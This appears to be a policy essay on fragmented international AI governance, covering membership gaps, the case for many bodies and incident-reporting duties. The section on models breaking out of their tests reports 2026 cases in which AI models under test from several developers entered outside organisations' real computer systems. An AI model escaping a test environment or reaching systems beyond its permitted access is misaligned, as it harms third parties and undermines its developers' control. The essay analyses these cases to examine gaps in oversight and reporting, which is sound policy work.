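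The count also leaves out regional bodies. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) describes the union as building its own institutions to help design global rules instead of only receiving them. If African Union membership counted, all 54 African countries would belong to at least one body, and the total would fall from 118 to 70.

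The figure still holds, but it is a better measure of who gets to negotiate than of who is protected. Italy was in all seven initiatives, but most were non-binding declarations, and Italians get far more protection from the EU's AI Act. A country in none of them could still pass a strict law of its own. Many apparently have done little. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes a database of 734 AI policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations, so at least 115 UN members have no entry, though the researchers may have missed some policies.

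The count also indicates which governments can forum shop. A government that belongs to none of the seven bodies has to accept what other governments decide or try to start a new body.

### Who has joined since 2024

Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so counting it would reduce the number of countries left out from 118 to zero. But the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that there is still no consensus on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them.

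WAICO is outside the UN, so it would fit the original method better. At least five of its 38 founding members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) belong to the G20 and so were never among the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives. Even if all the other 33 members were among them, 85 countries would remain outside both WAICO and the initiatives. American-led coalitions and later summits have probably included some of these countries, so the current number is likely lower.

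Some medium-sized countries are now well connected to international AI bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 20 jurisdictions, including Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and Chile. Fourteen belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and 16 are Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a group that supports the G7's work on AI. But the researchers chose the sample partly for participation in international AI governance, so these figures are weak evidence about smaller or poorer countries.

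*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly in September 2026, where several governments asked for more than representation. Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president proposed a global hub so that no country would be excluded from AI's basic benefits. Pakistan supported slowing the development of frontier models but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

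Pakistan's warning points to a difficulty in filling both gaps at once. Governments could reduce the danger from the strongest models by limiting who may build or obtain them, but countries without such models might then fall further behind. A country that had no part in negotiating the limits would have more reason to suspect that they were meant to keep it behind.

### Models that broke out of their tests

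Cihon and colleagues named two dangers that existing bodies do not cover: cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence. A third emerged in 2026, when several companies disclosed that models under test had entered the real computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents were not cyberwarfare, because nobody had ordered an attack.

OpenAI was the first, confirming in July an intrusion at Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic announced on its website that its models had hacked three organisations (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Three different Claude models were responsible, according to *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth case. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing,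 and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

The public learned of Anthropic's first three cases because the company published them, only about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other companies to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to speak up. If so, this is a small success for polycentric governance, since companies learned from each other without a central body telling them to.

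In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic mentions a separate incident that British government testers had reported. Their report depended on a national body with unusual access to the models, and most countries have no comparable body.

### Who had to report, and to whom

New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law takes effect until the start of 2027. In July 2026, the relevant duties came from California and the EU.

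Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that entered a company's systems without hurting anyone would probably not meet either test.

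An incident could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Based on that finding, it probably had no duty to report them to California, although the law is new and the state might read it differently.

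The EU's rules fit these incidents better. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, such as five days from when the developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Of the four companies, only Meta had not signed the code.

Even so, this duty may not apply to unreleased models, because it is unclear whether the act covers them. The Commission also could not fine developers until three days after Anthropic's first announcement.

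Suppose a model under test enters a company's systems on 1 June, nobody is hurt, and the developer first notices on 20 July. If the EU code applies, the developer has until 25 July to send its first report to the AI Office. California would probably receive no report. New York's law will allow 72 hours, so its deadline would be 23 July if the incident met the state's definition.

Each of these periods starts when the developer learns of the incident, so the seven weeks before that don't count toward any deadline. A developer that monitors its tests carelessly will also have fewer incidents to report. The reporting duties therefore depend on other rules that require developers to monitor their models.

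If the company were in Ghana, any report from the developer would go to Brussels, and none of these reporting duties would ensure that the Ghanaian government heard about the intrusion. The company might learn of it from the developer, its own security staff or the news. Ghana has little influence over AI rules, and other countries' rules only partly cover this danger.

Outside the EU, no international body could require a report. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had proposed a UN dialogue where countries could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity. An intrusion that a company's own security staff could handle would not meet that description, and the two meetings a year that the advisory body envisaged would be too infrequent for a live emergency.

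The Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September, can impose duties on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced that month may be more useful, at least to them.

International criminal law is also a poor fit. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its members to criminalize entering a computer system intentionally and without permission. When a model breaks into a system during a test, its developer may have been careless but not intended the break-in.

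There is no sign that any of the companies chose where to run its tests to avoid a reporting duty. The gap arose because there was no suitable rule, and it would have existed even if nobody had shopped for a forum or moved to a lenient country.

### The later case for many bodies

Several writers have defended having many bodies since 2020, though most of them accept that it has costs. Klein and Patrick made one of the fullest defenses in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year earlier, three founders of OpenAI had proposed an equivalent for AI of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and the UN secretary-general had supported the idea. By March 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded.

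They gave three reasons to prefer a regime complex. AI governance needs progress on several problems at once, and different institutions can divide the work. Governments can also choose each body's members to suit its subject, so that some bodies include every country and others only those with similar values or the relevant technology. Finally, governments can begin with non-binding norms instead of waiting years for a treaty.

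Klein and Patrick wanted the system as a whole to build scientific understanding, set standards, spread the benefits and promote collective security. They conceded that nobody would be in charge, so there could be gaps and duplication. To address this, they proposed that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset.

By 2026 governments shared many principles, but the gap in incident reporting remained. A government can endorse safety and accountability without deciding which organisation should receive an urgent incident report. A division of labour also requires someone to assign the work, and the maps show little sign of that. But the dataset ends in 2024, the year Klein and Patrick wrote, so it cannot show whether the system became better organised later.

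They also admitted that dissatisfied countries could shop for forums or create rival bodies. To moderate this, they proposed wider participation on some issues, and they praised Britain for inviting China to the Bletchley summit. China attended, and founded WAICO less than three years later. Being invited to one summit evidently did not remove China's wish for an organisation of its own, but this does not refute the remedy, since WAICO has not weakened a stricter body.

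Klein and Patrick mentioned cyberspace as a cautionary example, where disagreement among the major powers had left governance extremely fragmented. The 2026 incidents were breaches of computer security, so they fell within a field where, by this account, having many bodies had already worked badly.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in the journal *International Affairs*, proposed strengthening the existing weak regime complex, which they considered the most desirable and realistic option. They saw its institutions as a promising foundation, but thought that rivalry between states, dysfunctional international organisations and disagreement over priorities made substantial cooperation difficult.

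US opposition is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a central body would have filled the gaps. The United States opposed even a UN panel of experts with no powers, so it would hardly have let a new world organisation investigate its leading companies.

The response to Chernobyl suggests that a central body can still help in an emergency. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention under the IAEA that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union signed at once. The IAEA was already a permanent organisation with technical staff and wide membership, so governments did not have to argue about where to negotiate.

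By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the closest equivalent for AI was the channel between the United States and China. Chernobyl was a far worse event, which may be the main reason governments moved faster in 1986. The comparison supports part of what Roberts and colleagues recommend, because governments then gave the new task to an existing organisation. With AI, however, dozens of organisations could claim the task and none is the obvious choice.

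In 2025, Brookings called consolidation premature and a poor match for problems as complex and new as those of advanced AI. It noted that the website of that year's Paris summit called AI governance "piecemeal" but also rejected a single initiative as the answer. The reporting rules are a reasonable example in Brookings' favour. California's definition starts from injury and catastrophe, while the EU's code has a deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches. If one worldwide rule with California's definition had covered the 2026 incidents, perhaps no regulator anywhere would have had a right to a report.

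Governments can learn from such differences only if they see the results. A regulator that receives five confidential reports can tell a regulator elsewhere little about them, and neither knows how many incidents went unreported. The argument for experimenting therefore also supports sharing incident information between jurisdictions, which existing laws do not guarantee.

Another Brookings article, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), describes researchers' discussion of a report on decoding AI governance. Better maps help officials avoid duplication and may reveal areas that no existing body covers before an accident happens there, though someone still has to fill those gaps. The article appeared on 17 July 2026, only days before the first of the summer's disclosures.

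Maps can also make it easier to work across many forums. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023, last updated in February 2026) is meant to help people who work on AI and human rights decide where to spend limited time and money. Their need for a guide supports the 2020 worry about the burden of attending so many forums.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is the most optimistic defence of fragmentation. It mostly concerns differences between national rules, and it predicts that companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. It also predicts that much of AI governance will develop within the organisations that use the technology, such as banks, drug laboratories and city governments.

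This may well be right about credit decisions and medical diagnosis, where the bank or hospital chooses a system and can demand safeguards. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes from a test. Hugging Face was not using the models that broke into it the way a bank uses a credit system. Countries with few lawyers and no leading developers are also badly placed to benefit from competing to navigate incompatible rules.

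These writers mostly object to putting all of AI under one organisation. A single contact point for serious incidents would be much smaller. California, New York and the EU could keep their different definitions and deadlines, and agree to pass on any report that concerned another country. The Ghanaian company in the example would then hear about the intrusion even if its government belonged to none of the seven initiatives. The United States and China could decline to take part, but the EU would still pass on some of their companies' reports.
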